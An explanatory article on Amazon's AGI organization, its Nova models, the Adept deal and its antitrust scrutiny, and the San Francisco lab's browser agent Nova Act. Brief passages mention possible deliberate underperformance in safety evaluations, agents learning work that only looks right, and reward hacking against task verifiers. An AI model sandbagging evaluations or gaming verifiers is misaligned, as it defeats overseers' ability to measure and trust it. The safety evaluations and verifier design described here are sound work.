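# Amazon's AGI organization under Rohit Prasad and the AGI SF Lab led by David Luan

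## Amazon's AGI organization under Rohit Prasad, 2023 to 2025

Amazon's AGI organization built the company's largest artificial intelligence models from 2023 to 2025 under Rohit Prasad, formerly the head scientist of the Alexa voice assistant. Its main product was Amazon Nova, a family of models that Amazon uses internally and sells access to through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). From December 2024 the organization also included the AGI SF Lab, a small research team in San Francisco led by David Luan, who had come from the startup Adept. Prasad left at the end of 2025 and Luan in February 2026, and Amazon closed the San Francisco site that July.

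AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. At Amazon it was also the name of a department. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Large language models (LLMs), which learn by predicting text, are the best-known kind. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models available at the time. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task in several steps.

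Prasad's background was in speech recognition. He has a master's degree in electrical engineering from the Illinois Institute of Technology and an MBA from MIT (Brice, 2024, *Amazon’s AGI boss*). Boston University's biographical page, *Rohit Prasad*, lists nearly 14 years at the research company Raytheon BBN Technologies and then 12 at Amazon. According to the Illinois Institute of Technology, his early work at Amazon included far-field speech recognition, which lets a device pick up a voice from across a room.

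### How the group began

Prasad took charge of all of Alexa in November 2022, the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the summer of 2023, chief executive Andy Jassy wrote to staff that Amazon already had several LLMs in different parts of the company and would now "pool some resources centrally to build our most ambitious LLMs". Prasad would lead the team and report directly to Jassy. The trade site Voicebot quoted the leaked note in *Amazon Puts Alexa Leader Rohit Prasad in Charge of Generative AI Program*. The quoted passage discusses only language models and does not mention AGI.

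The AGI name was public by September 2023. Prasad told Albergotti (2023), in *Alexa, will generative AI make you more useful?*, that Amazon had been working toward general intelligence for a long time and had "just formalized that into an AGI organization".

Apart from several dozen recruits from Adept, the group consisted almost entirely of Alexa staff and executives. *How Amazon Built a Key AI Team*, by Theo Wayt of The Information, cites one former senior Alexa employee's estimate that Prasad brought about 8,000 of the 10,000 people who had worked under him at Alexa. The move probably changed reporting lines more than it changed people's work, since Prasad kept some responsibility for Alexa afterward and presumably only a fraction of the 8,000 ever trained a large model.

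These people knew speech, and they knew how to connect software to real devices. As an example, Prasad told Albergotti that if a person says "it's hot in here", an ordinary LLM might suggest a trip to the beach, but Alexa should offer to turn down the house's thermostat. *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI* (Goldman, 2024) describes what the group lacked, drawing on interviews with more than a dozen former employees.

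The old Alexa was a collection of small models and thousands of handwritten rules that turned requests into actions. Users had learned to speak to it in short commands, which Amazon calls "utterances". Half a billion devices had therefore produced very little conversation for training a chatbot, and teams had to generate artificial dialogues. Goldman reported that Amazon had trained the new Alexa model on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3. For fine-tuning, the later stage of training that adapts a model to particular tasks, a former research scientist said Amazon had about 1 million examples, half of them high quality. Meta had used 10 million. The same scientist said that most of the team's Nvidia chips were A100s rather than H100s, the most powerful available.

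Alexa's division into separate domains made this worse. The teams for home, music, shopping and other domains each wanted to fine-tune the shared model on their own data. When the Music team trained the model after the Home team had, it got worse at Home tasks, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One scientist described tuning for 12 domains at once as "almost a lottery".

Amazon's spokesperson told Goldman that these details were "dated", that the company had hundreds of thousands of GPUs and other AI chips, and that it had not made Alexa a lower priority. The claim that the details were dated is weak, since many of the sources had left within the previous six months. The company-wide chip count doesn't show how many of the newest chips the Alexa scientists could use. But the sources were anonymous, and some of the most specific numbers seem to come from a single person.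 The new Alexa was clearly delayed, since Amazon demonstrated it in September 2023 and had still not released it in December 2024. That November, Fortune (2024) quoted an internal memo in which Amazon employees called latency, the wait before an answer, "a critical issue".

### The Nova models

Amazon introduced Nova in December 2024 at AWS's re:Invent conference. Prasad said the company had about 1,000 generative AI applications under way internally and had designed the models to address the problems developers of those applications kept running into, especially cost and speed. Amazon credited the Nova technical report to "Amazon Artificial General Intelligence" (Amazon, 2025).

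Nova Micro handled only text and was the fastest. Nova Lite, the cheap option, and Nova Pro, the all-round one, also took in images and video. Amazon promised a fourth model, Nova Premier, for early 2025, meant for complex reasoning and for distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Nova Canvas generated images, and Nova Reel generated short videos. Customers reached all of them through Bedrock, an AWS service that also offers models from other companies, including Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested $8 billion. When Fortune's Jeremy Kahn asked why Amazon needed its own models as well, Prasad answered that customers want choice in models, as they do in databases.

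The second generation came in December 2025. Nova 2 Lite was a low-cost reasoning model, meaning one that works through intermediate steps before it answers, and customers could set how much of this it did. Nova 2 Pro was the most capable. Nova 2 Sonic held spoken conversations, and Nova 2 Omni took in text, images, video and speech and produced both text and images. (By July 2026 Amazon was scaling back Premier, Omni, Canvas and Reel, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026).)

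Amazon published its own comparisons with rivals both times. The table shows those for the Pro models, taken from Amazon (2024) and the Nova 2 announcement.

| Nova model | Rival | Benchmarks on which Nova was equal or better |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro (December 2024) | OpenAI GPT-4o | 17 of 20 |
| | Google Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16 of 21 |
| | Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9 of 20 |
| Nova 2 Pro (December 2025) | Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 of 16 |
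| | OpenAI GPT-5.1 | 8 of 16 |
| | Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 of 19 |
| | Google Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 of 18 |

In its 2024 comparison, Amazon called two models equal whenever the 95% confidence intervals of their scores overlapped, so "equal or better" counted every statistical tie in Nova's favor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was clearly ahead of Nova Pro on 11 of the 20 tests. The price claim was stronger: Amazon said that Micro, Lite and Pro cost at least 75 percent less than the best models of their class on Bedrock. *Competitive Performance, Competitive Prices*, from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, also judged Nova Pro roughly comparable to its main rivals. The newsletter disclosed that Ng sits on Amazon's board.

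Amazon's 2025 models ranked a little behind the best on an outside measure. DeepLearning.AI's *Amazon Steps Forward* cited an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that combines ten benchmarks. Nova 2 Pro, at a medium reasoning setting, scored 62, a large improvement on the 32 scored by Nova Premier, from the previous generation. The leader, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 73. Amazon reached first place on a few individual tests, such as one of customer-service agents, where Nova 2 Pro tied for the top score.

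The more unusual product of December 2025 was Nova Forge, a service costing $100,000 a year that lets companies train their own versions of Nova. Prasad told theCUBE, a technology broadcaster, that a company wanting a model with deep knowledge of its own business had three other options. It could fine-tune a closed model, but that changes the model only superficially. It could continue training an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, but without the original training data the model starts to lose its general skills. Or it could train a model from scratch, which few companies can afford. Forge customers instead receive copies of Nova saved at several stages of its training and mix their own data with data Amazon has curated, so that the model keeps its general skills while it learns the new material. Alexa's Home and Music teams had run into the same loss of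 skills, known as catastrophic forgetting.

Prasad acknowledged that when a new Nova model comes out, customers can carry over most of their earlier work but can't easily transfer the results of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. He called this an unsolved scientific problem.

### What Prasad meant by AGI

Prasad was talking about general intelligence before the group existed. In a 2022 keynote covered by VentureBeat, he described the path from "ambient intelligence" (background computing that anticipates people's needs) to "generalizable intelligence". Amazon Science's *"Ambient intelligence" will accelerate advances in general AI* set out a similar view under his name. In September 2023, he defined AGI to Albergotti as AI "capable of any tasks that you want it to do" that learns with little human input. He called LLMs "a waypoint" toward AGI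 and Alexa one of AGI's "biggest manifestations".

A year later, Chow (2024), in the TIME profile *Rohit Prasad*, described AGI as Prasad's "north star". Prasad wrote to Chow that the number of years it takes to get there is unimportant: "What matters is the journey that drives us". At Fortune's Brainstorm AI conference in December 2024, an interviewer asked him whether progress in language models had hit a wall. Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon’s top AI exec says industry concerns*, reported his reply: "Every time we come close to a wall, there's a new dimension." Prasad also said that AI had to get good at tasks like ordering an Uber or booking a restaurant table, which take no great intellect but a lot of knowledge of the world.

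In *Inside Amazon's Model Factory*, an interview from the venture firm Madrona's 2025 IA Summit, Prasad named a milestone on the way to AGI: an AI that can do "everything you and I can do at expert level through a computer". Nova Act, the San Francisco lab's browser agent, was a step toward it. That December, he gave theCUBE almost the same description as a "practical definition" of AGI itself, to be multiplied across many fields of expertise. He added that AGI in this sense is "not very measurable and that's okay in my mind". He judged AI by whether it made a person's life better or a company more profitable.

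So the target had narrowed from any task to tasks people do at a computer. That is a reasonable goal for a cloud company, and agents can approach it gradually. But if AGI is hard to measure and its date doesn't matter, nobody outside Amazon could check whether the organization was getting closer to it.

### The argument against benchmarks

Just before the Nova 2 launch, Prasad told Heath (2025), in *Amazon's anti-benchmark AI bet*, "I want real-world utility. None of these benchmarks are real." He said a fair comparison would require every developer to use the same training data and the test questions to stay completely hidden from the models beforehand, neither of which happens in the industry. Without these conditions, a high score may only mean that a model has seen the questions or similar ones.

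Alex Heath found the view contrarian and "convenient". When they spoke, the previous flagship Nova model ranked 79th on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

Prasad's point about hidden test questions is sound, but his demand for identical training data is harder to defend. Identical data would help a scientist compare training methods, but a customer choosing between two finished products doesn't need it, and Amazon itself does not disclose exactly what Nova trained on. Leaked test material also does little to explain the 79th place, because LMArena's users write their own questions. LMArena's voters may reward a pleasing style over a correct answer, but that isn't the objection Prasad made to Heath. Amazon also announced Nova 2 that same week with counts of its benchmark wins against seven rival models.

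Prasad made a better argument about benchmarks in remarks to theCUBE, which SiliconANGLE's *Nova Forge aims to close AI’s domain knowledge gap* (2025) also reported. He said companies try a new model because its public scores look great, and then "the production reality sets in" because the model has no knowledge of their particular business. That problem would remain even if the benchmark were perfectly clean. Amazon also used this argument to sell Nova Forge. Publishing how customized models perform on customers' real work would test it, but Amazon mostly offered testimonials, such as Reddit's account of replacing several content moderation models with one.

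### AGI in name

GeekWire wrote in 2026 that the group, "despite its name", had always focused more on frontier models than on what the industry considers AGI. The record up to 2025 mostly supports this. In his founding note, Jassy asked for large language models. The organization shipped models for businesses and advertised them on price and speed, and Prasad described its work to Madrona as a "model factory" that had released eight Nova models in eight months.

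The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because companies that openly pursue AGI, including OpenAI, also spend most of their effort on frontier models, which they expect to lead to AGI. Prasad thought something more was necessary. He told theCUBE that LLMs were limited in using memory, handling long contexts and learning on their own. He said little in public about any large research program at the organization on those limits. The San Francisco lab's work on agents that use a computer came closest to his own definition of AGI.

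### Safety and responsible AI

In his interviews, Prasad mostly treated responsibility as a matter of reliability and trust. With Albergotti, he used "aligning" a model to mean, in part, training it not to make things up. With Kahn, he discussed energy use and licensing data from publishers. The organization's position on more severe dangers is in *Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which Amazon published in 2025 in connection with that year's AI summit in Paris. By that December, Amazon was one of twelve companies with such a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR had commented on Amazon's draft.

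The framework sets three "critical capability thresholds". A model crosses one if it can do any of the following:

- give a non-expert enough interactive help, beyond what public research and tools offer, to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- give a moderately skilled attacker enough help, again beyond public sources, to discover new high-value software vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation;
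- replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks, for instance by speeding up work on such weapons.

Amazon promised not to deploy a model publicly without adequate safeguards if it crosses any of these thresholds. Evaluators report a crossing to the senior vice president in charge of the model's development (Prasad, for Nova), the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders then decide whether to release the model, and outsiders have no vote in that decision.

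Amazon's researchers first published results under the framework in July 2025, in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi et al., 2025), which concluded that the model was safe to release. But the model did not reliably refuse dangerous questions about biology. An outside firm, Nemesys Insights, gave it 120 prompts on synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems. It answered 78 of them directly, including 44 that experts had marked as ones it definitely should not answer. The direct answers were highly accurate but only moderately complete. Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold.

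METR found that Premier's solutions to machine learning tasks either failed to run or fell well short of the reference versions, and it agreed that the model was below the threshold for automated research. But Amazon's safety filters had been on during some of the trials, and METR advised repeating those with the filters off to rule out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

The second evaluation, of Nova 2 Lite, came in January 2026. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli et al., 2026) placed this model below all three thresholds too. This time Nemesys ran a study with nearly 800 participants and found that the model meaningfully improved the technical side of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring. With guidance, the model solved six of 40 practice hacking challenges,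 compared with three for Premier, and most of the gains were on easy ones. Amazon's own staff did the cybersecurity testing; the two outside reviewers covered only weapons and automated research. METR based its verdict on automated research mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied.

Krishna and colleagues said reports on other Nova models would follow as the models became generally available. Nova 2 Pro, the stronger model, had been open to Forge customers since December.

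## The 2024 deal with Adept

On June 28, 2024, Amazon hired the chief executive of Adept, a San Francisco startup that built AI agents, along with four other co-founders and most of its staff. Amazon licensed Adept's technology but did not buy the company. Reporters often call this kind of deal a "reverse acqui-hire". In an ordinary acqui-hire, the buyer purchases the whole startup to get its employees. The recruits brought experience with agents to a group that had come almost entirely from Alexa, and they later became the core of the AGI SF Lab.

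### What Adept was

Adept launched publicly in April 2022 with $65 million from investors led by the venture firms Greylock and Addition. Its chief executive, David Luan, had been head of engineering at OpenAI. He helped ship the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E there, according to Tech Brew's *Adept wants to make an AI assistant that just gets you* (2022). He then led Google's large model program. Two of his co-founders, Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, had helped invent the transformer, the neural network design behind most LLMs.

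At Google, the three had trained larger and larger transformers and found that a model like GPT-3 could write good prose but couldn't do anything on a computer. "True general intelligence requires Transformers that can act", Luan said in Adept's launch announcement. The company planned to train a model to use every software tool that people use. Prasad later defined AGI similarly, as an AI that can do whatever an expert can do through a computer.

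Fortune (2022) described an early demonstration in which a user complained that the horizontal axis of a chart was hard to read, and the software angled the labels without being told how to fix the problem. It then fetched US unemployment figures from the internet and charted them. Vaswani wanted the software eventually to take a question as vague as how a business was losing customers, analyze the data and produce a report without further instructions.

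In March 2023 Adept raised another $350 million in a round led by General Catalyst and Spark Capital, with Microsoft and Nvidia among the other investors. Adept (2023) promised an "AI teammate" for every office worker, based on a model called ACT-1 that carried out plain-language requests in other companies' software. Garfinkle and Goldman (2024) recounted in *AI startup Adept has been in talks with Microsoft, sources say* that Forbes, citing anonymous sources, had put the company's value at "at least" $1 billion.

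Vaswani and Parmar left Adept in late 2022 to start another agent company, Essential AI. Garfinkle and Goldman reported that Adept struggled to win major customers. Adept was more positive in a June 2024 blog post, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Hires Founders From Enterprise AI Startup To Support 'AGI' Team*, where it wrote of "happy beta customers" and of automating workflows with up to dozens of steps. Both accounts can be true, since customers who like a trial version may still bring in far less money than it costs to train foundation models.

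By the spring of 2024 Adept was looking for a partner or a buyer. It held talks with Meta, which decided against a deal, according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts*. In mid-June, two sources told Garfinkle and Goldman that Adept had signed a term sheet with Microsoft for something other than a standard acquisition. Microsoft replied that it had "zero intent to purchase the company in whole or in part". That denial did not rule out a license-and-hire deal like the one Microsoft had made in March with the chatbot startup Inflection AI. Ten days later, Adept announced that its leaders were going to Amazon.

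Adept said in its blog post that pursuing both general intelligence and a business product would have meant "spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models". This is believable, since the company had raised $415 million in two years without a successful product and the cost of training competitive models was still rising.

### The terms

Luan moved to Amazon with co-founders Augustus Odena, Maxwell Nye, Erich Elsen and Kelsey Szot, as well as other employees. Amazon licensed Adept's agent technology, its family of multimodal models (which handle both images and text) and a few datasets. The license was non-exclusive, so Adept could keep using the technology and license it to others. Adept's owners stayed the same, and it kept its business product. Zach Brock, its head of engineering, became chief executive, and the company said it would focus on agents that ran on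 its existing models.

Amazon declined to disclose the price, but press reports put the license fee at about $330 million. Albergotti (2024), in *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back*, reported that Adept itself would receive around $25 million and that its investors, who had put in $414 million, would roughly get their money back. Adept's founders arranged the repayment out of Amazon's money, rather than Amazon paying the investors directly. Some of Albergotti's sources said that Luan oversaw the repayment.

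A full refund to investors plus $25 million for Adept comes to about $439 million, roughly $110 million more than the reported fee. Adept may have covered the difference with unspent cash, or the investors may have recovered less than "roughly" suggests and taken a loss. Either way, they made little or nothing on a company reportedly worth $1 billion 15 months earlier.

Reports differ on how many of Adept's employees left for Amazon. US senators who later objected to the deal cited a report that "close to 66%" of the staff had moved. Amazon said that about 20 people remained at Adept. GeekWire counted around 100 employees on LinkedIn, and Adept wouldn't give a number. If the 20 were the remaining third, Adept had about 60 employees and about 40 went to Amazon. With a staff of 100, 80 percent would have left. The smaller total seems more likely, since Albergotti also reported that about a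 third stayed and LinkedIn counts can include people who haven't updated their profiles.

### Prasad's memo

Prasad announced the hires in a memo to staff, which Amazon gave to GeekWire. Luan would lead a team called "AGI Autonomy" and report to Prasad. Most of the recruits would report to Luan, while a few product designers would join the devices division. Luan also took over Amazon's existing Automations team, led by Shiv Vitaladevuni. That team used foundation models to automate work "in virtual and physical environments", so Luan's responsibilities extended beyond office software.

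Prasad wrote that the license would "accelerate our roadmap for building digital agents that can automate software workflows". Apart from the names of teams, he mentioned general intelligence only at the end, where he said he expected the recruits to help "on our quest to achieving AGI". He didn't define the term or explain how automating workflows would lead to AGI, although Adept had been making that argument since 2022.

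Prasad also made the move sound small. Besides the five founders, he welcomed "a few other deeply talented team members" and said "several" of their colleagues would stay. If about 40 people moved, the "few" were about 35. Amazon had a reason to play down the numbers, because federal regulators were already investigating Microsoft's deal with Inflection, but the memo doesn't prove that this was why Prasad chose those words.

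Prasad's short welcome note did not mention safety or promise, as Adept's announcements had, to keep people "in the driver's seat". Companies don't usually set out safety policies in welcome notes, and Amazon didn't publish its framework for severe risks until the following year. Still, an agent that works in a company's software can do damage that a chatbot's wrong answer can't do on its own.

### Why regulators cared

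In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department of mergers above a certain size, so that the agencies can examine them before they close. The threshold is $133.9 million as of 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). Companies that make license-and-hire deals often take the view that they don't have to file, since they aren't buying the startup. The agencies may then learn of a deal only after the employees have moved, when it is hard to undo.

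Officials also worry about what happens to the startup. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) explains that a large company might eliminate a young competitor without buying it, by taking away its ability to compete.

Under a federal rule, the agencies disregard any device that companies use to avoid the notification law, and judge the deal by its substance. The Adept deal was in substance much like an acquisition, since Amazon got the chief executive, most of the staff and the right to use the technology, and the investors got their money back. But Adept kept its models and could sell to anyone, including Amazon's rivals. The rule also applies only if the purpose was to avoid the law, and Amazon told reporters that it had no interest in owning Adept's business or technology, which would be an innocent explanation for the deal's structure.

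### The senators' letter and the FTC inquiry

On July 11, 2024, Senators Ron Wyden, Peter Welch and Elizabeth Warren asked the FTC to investigate the deal on the same basis as Microsoft's deal with Inflection. In their letter (Office of Senator Wyden, 2024), they argued that Amazon had "effectively acquired the company" while avoiding the filing that would have alerted regulators. They also saw a conflict of interest because Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, which had been competing with Adept to build large general-purpose models.

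The complaint about the filing is stronger than the one about competition. Adept had competed with Anthropic in a sense, but it had no successful product and said it couldn't keep training foundation models without constant fundraising. If it was going to give up on those models anyway, the deal removed little competition, a possibility the senators didn't address. But a merger review would have been the obvious way to find out whether it was, since regulators could have asked for Adept's financial records and the offers it had received.

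Within days of the letter, Reuters' *FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* reported that the agency had asked Amazon for more information. CNBC confirmed the inquiry through its own source. The inquiry was informal, and Reuters cautioned that such inquiries don't necessarily lead to an official investigation. Amazon, Adept and the FTC declined to comment to Reuters. The senators later wrote that their letter had prompted the inquiry. The timing is consistent with that, but the FTC was already looking into the Inflection deal and might have questioned Amazon anyway.

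### The case for such deals

Albergotti argued that the deal could be taken at face value. In his view, Adept had people, a sales business and AI models, and Amazon wanted only the people. It could have hired them one by one with large bonuses. But founders who may want to raise money again have a strong reason not to leave their investors with nothing, and the payment solved that problem. Microsoft gave a similar explanation for the $650 million it paid Inflection, saying the money repaid investors in full and prevented lawsuits over trade secrets.

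This argument explains the hiring well but understates the value of the license. Prasad told his staff that Adept's technology would speed up Amazon's work, so he evidently saw some value in it. If Albergotti is right that Amazon didn't want the models, most of the $330 million was in effect the price of the team, and the deal looks more like a purchase.

Luan defended the arrangement as "perfectly rational" in an August 2025 interview (Ha, 2025, *Amazon AGI Labs chief defends his reverse acquihire*). Albergotti had written earlier that the founders thought they could better pursue general intelligence inside Amazon, which could afford much larger models. MIT professor Michael Cusumano told the Associated Press (2024) that acqui-hires had been common in the technology industry for decades.

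Both sides appeal to the effect on startups. Albergotti warned that venture capitalists would invest more cautiously if regulators blocked these deals. The Federation of American Scientists has warned that the deals themselves could have that effect. Venture funds depend on a few enormous successes to make up for many failures, and a license-and-hire deal can take away a startup's chance to become one. Albergotti described what Adept's investors got as "refunds", when they needed big returns. That supports the federation's worry only if Adept would otherwise have succeeded, and Albergotti thought its investors could have lost everything without the deal.

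The FTC had also raised a concern in 2023 that large companies would lock up scarce talent. Luan later claimed that Adept's "tech/people now drive computer-use efforts at every major lab", according to CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*. This is a founder's boast and hard to check, but if it is partly true, Amazon didn't lock up Adept's expertise for long.

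### No known action against Amazon

The FTC returned to the subject in January 2026 under a new chairman, Andrew Ferguson. In a television interview covered in Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026), he said, "We are beginning to examine these acqui-hires." He was speaking about the practice in general, and said the aim was to make sure that companies weren't using it to get around merger review.

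On February 4, Warren and Wyden, now joined by Senator Richard Blumenthal, urged the FTC and the Justice Department to scrutinize newer deals by Meta, Google and Nvidia and to block or reverse any that broke antitrust law. They mentioned Adept only as background in their letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). By then, the reported prices of such deals had grown enormously.

| Deal | Date | Reported price |
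|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | about $650 million |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | about $330 million |
| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | more than $14 billion, including a 49 percent stake |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion |

The law remained unsettled. *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026), a February note by the law firm Mintz, found little public guidance or litigation on such deals. In June 2026 Ferguson told MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, that the FTC was "actively studying whether the tools we have are sufficient". He said the agency had become better at spotting the deals before they closed. He doubted that many AI companies were buying rivals just to shut them down, because competition between model developers was so intense, but said he would act if he saw documents showing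 such a plan.

Neither agency has announced action against Amazon over Adept, and the FTC has not said how its 2024 inquiry ended. A challenge now could undo little of the deal, because Luan has left Amazon and the San Francisco site has closed.

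## The AGI SF Lab and its agent, Nova Act

Amazon announced the AGI SF Lab on December 9, 2024, the week after it introduced the Nova models. David Luan led it with Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher and Berkeley professor who had come to Amazon from the startup Covariant. In their announcement on Amazon's research site, the two promised a startup's agility, a large company's resources and "high-risk, high-payoff research". The team from Adept formed the lab's core, and Luan and Abbeel planned to hire a few dozen more people, including some from physics, mathematics and quantitative finance.

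They wanted to keep the lab small so that each person would have more computing power. Luan explained this more fully in *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, an August 2025 interview with Heath for The Verge. In ordinary software, he said, one engineer can build the save button while another works on cloud storage, but in model training every decision affects the others because they all end up in a single model, so extra people soon get in each other's way.

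The lab's first goal was agents that can perform actions in the real world, learn from human feedback, correct their own course and "infer our goals". Luan and Abbeel were most excited about three lines of research:

- Combining LLMs with reinforcement learning, to improve reasoning and planning. An LLM has read a great deal about how people do things, and reinforcement learning would let it practice them.
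- Learned world models, which predict what an action will lead to. An agent with a good one could work out what will happen if it presses "Submit" before pressing it.
- Extending agents to physical environments, which is Abbeel's field. Luan told Heath he saw no reason why the lab's training methods wouldn't carry over to robots.

Most of the lab's later publications were about reinforcement learning. Its agent, Nova Act, works only in software, and Amazon's later account of how the lab trained it does not mention learned world models.

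The founding announcement does not mention safety either, although two of the four abilities also raise alignment problems, which concern getting an AI system to do what people want. An agent that learns from human feedback may learn to produce work that only looks right to the person checking it. An agent that infers goals can infer the wrong one and, for example, book the cheapest flight for someone who also needed to arrive before noon. Luan and Abbeel presented both abilities only as ways to make agents more useful. Their post was short and meant partly for recruiting, so the omission is weak evidence about what the researchers worked on.

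### Prasad and the lab

The lab was part of Prasad's organization, but he spoke about it only briefly in public. On the day of the announcement, Fortune's Jeremy Kahn asked him how Amazon was competing for talent. Prasad said the new "San Francisco AI Hub" was crucial for this, and that Amazon had long had an office in Sunnyvale but needed to be in the city. He didn't discuss the lab's research.

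His statement for the March 2025 launch of Nova Act was mostly about a new website for trying out Nova models. In it, he listed the agent's developer toolkit among the site's "bleeding-edge capabilities". That December he told theCUBE that he was very proud of the team, and described its product as a way to automate tasks nobody enjoys, such as filling in forms and testing software. He linked the work to AGI mainly by defining AGI as expert-level use of a computer.

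At Madrona's 2025 summit, Prasad described Amazon's internal applications as "reinforcement learning gyms" where models could practice. GeekWire quoted him as saying that the fastest way to learn was in "real-world environments". The San Francisco lab also used the word "gyms" for simulated copies of software. Both uses are consistent with Luan's comments to Heath. He said that some team inside Amazon does almost every kind of work a Fortune 500 company does, from medical care to procurement, and that agents need private data and environments of this sort.

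Nova Act ran on a customized Nova model, and developers couldn't substitute another company's. Luan told VentureBeat that the model was "natively trained to act on the internet" rather than a general LLM with some extra software around it. He told Heath that the lab ran "pretty independently" but had contributed much of what it built back to the main Nova models.

### Luan's case for agents

At the March 2025 launch, Luan told GeekWire that agents were "the last missing piece on the path to general intelligence". He gave his reasons in the interview with Heath. He regards next-word prediction, which makes up most of an LLM's training, as a form of imitation in which the model learns which words usually follow which, without learning why. That is good enough for chat, but an agent has to know what its actions will cause, and Luan thought it could learn this only by trial and error. He borrowed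 a comparison from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, that nobody would learn tennis by spending 99 percent of the time watching videos and 1 percent playing.

Luan wanted to do for office work what DeepMind had done for Go, where its program played against earlier versions of itself in simulation until it found moves no human had played.

By August he was putting the claim more cautiously, calling this kind of training "one of the big missing pieces" and speaking of "four crucial remaining research problems left to AGI". His definition of AGI was also fairly modest. He would say "we're basically there" when a model could help a person do anything they wanted on a computer. He said he personally didn't care whether an AI could improve itself, the ability OpenAI's Sam Altman had recently used to describe AGI.

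The contrast between learning by imitation and learning from consequences is probably too sharp. The lab reported in *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* that extra training on mathematics and coding problems often made a model better at web tasks, even when that training included no web examples. When asked to find customer reviews in a store's administration pages, the model without this training tended to scroll for a while and give up, while the model with it was more likely to guess that reviews would be under Marketing and then User Content. So at least part of what an agent needs comes from general reasoning, where the leading LLM developers were ahead of Amazon.

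Heath raised this problem, saying that Nova was "not in the same conversation" as Claude, GPT-5 or Gemini. Luan replied that each change in how developers train models gives latecomers an opening, because the leaders have optimized for the old method. He thought Google had caught up this way when models began to handle images, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done so with reasoning models. He expected agents to give Amazon the same chance. His argument depends on the leaders being slow to change, but OpenAI and Anthropic already had models that could operate a computer. When Heath asked whether other labs were pursuing the same approach, Luan answered that Amazon cared about the problem "way more than everybody else".

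Heath also doubted that agents were fit for the job. He guessed that most of his listeners had either never used one or had tried one that failed, and he found it "terrifying" to imagine a system that makes things up operating his bank account. Luan largely agreed about the products of the time, which he said could take four times as long as doing the task by hand and failed one time in three. Luan, who left Amazon six months later, expected a breakthrough for agents comparable to GPT in less than a year.

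### How Nova Act works

Nova Act is for developers, who write a short program in Python. Amazon acknowledged at the launch that agents given a broad goal, like organizing a wedding, still needed constant supervision. Developers therefore break a task into small commands in plain English. In one demonstration, Nova Act ordered a salad for delivery every Tuesday. A developer could divide that task into finding the salad, adding it to the cart and checking out, with an extra instruction to decline any upsell.

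For each command, the system goes through a loop, which AWS's *Amazon Nova Act* (2025), the product's official "service card", lays out:

1. The toolkit takes a screenshot of the web page and sends it to the model along with the command.
2. The model reasons about what it sees and chooses an action, such as clicking a button or typing in a field.
3. Automated safety checks examine the model's output.
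4. Playwright, an open-source program for controlling browsers, carries out the action.
5. The toolkit takes a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the model judges that the command is complete.

That judgment can be wrong, so developers can put ordinary code between the commands to check, for example, that the cart contains exactly one salad. They can also have Playwright enter a password directly so that the model never sees it.

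### Training in gyms

Amazon trained the model partly on examples prepared by people and partly by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning took place in simulations, called gyms, because a half-trained agent on the open web will "click random buttons, delete data, or buy $5,000 items", as the lab wrote in the training recipe. Real websites also change, so a sequence of clicks that worked yesterday may be wrong today. Luan's examples of gyms included imitations of Salesforce, accounting software and a medical records system. By January 2026 the lab had gyms for dozens of kinds of application and thousands of tasks, according to Amazon's *The unseen work of building reliable AI agents*.

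Each task comes with a verifier, a program that decides whether the agent succeeded. For a task like sending an email, the verifier checks that the simulated database contains exactly one new email and that no unrelated record has changed. The agent gets its reward only if both conditions hold, even if it appears to have clicked "Send". Without the second condition, the agent could learn to delete other emails while sending the new one.

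Task wording matters too. "Buy a shirt" is a poor exercise because almost any shirt would satisfy it, whereas "Buy the cheapest blue cotton shirt available in size M" makes the agent search, filter and compare prices across several pages.

The lab also adjusted which tasks the model practiced, favoring those it currently completed about 30 to 70 percent of the time. When nearly every attempt at a task gets the same reward, the model has little to learn from comparing them. If a task succeeds with probability *p* and the reward is either 1 or 0, the variance of the reward is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a success rate of 50 percent, 0.21 at 30 or 70 percent, and under 0.05 at 95 percent.

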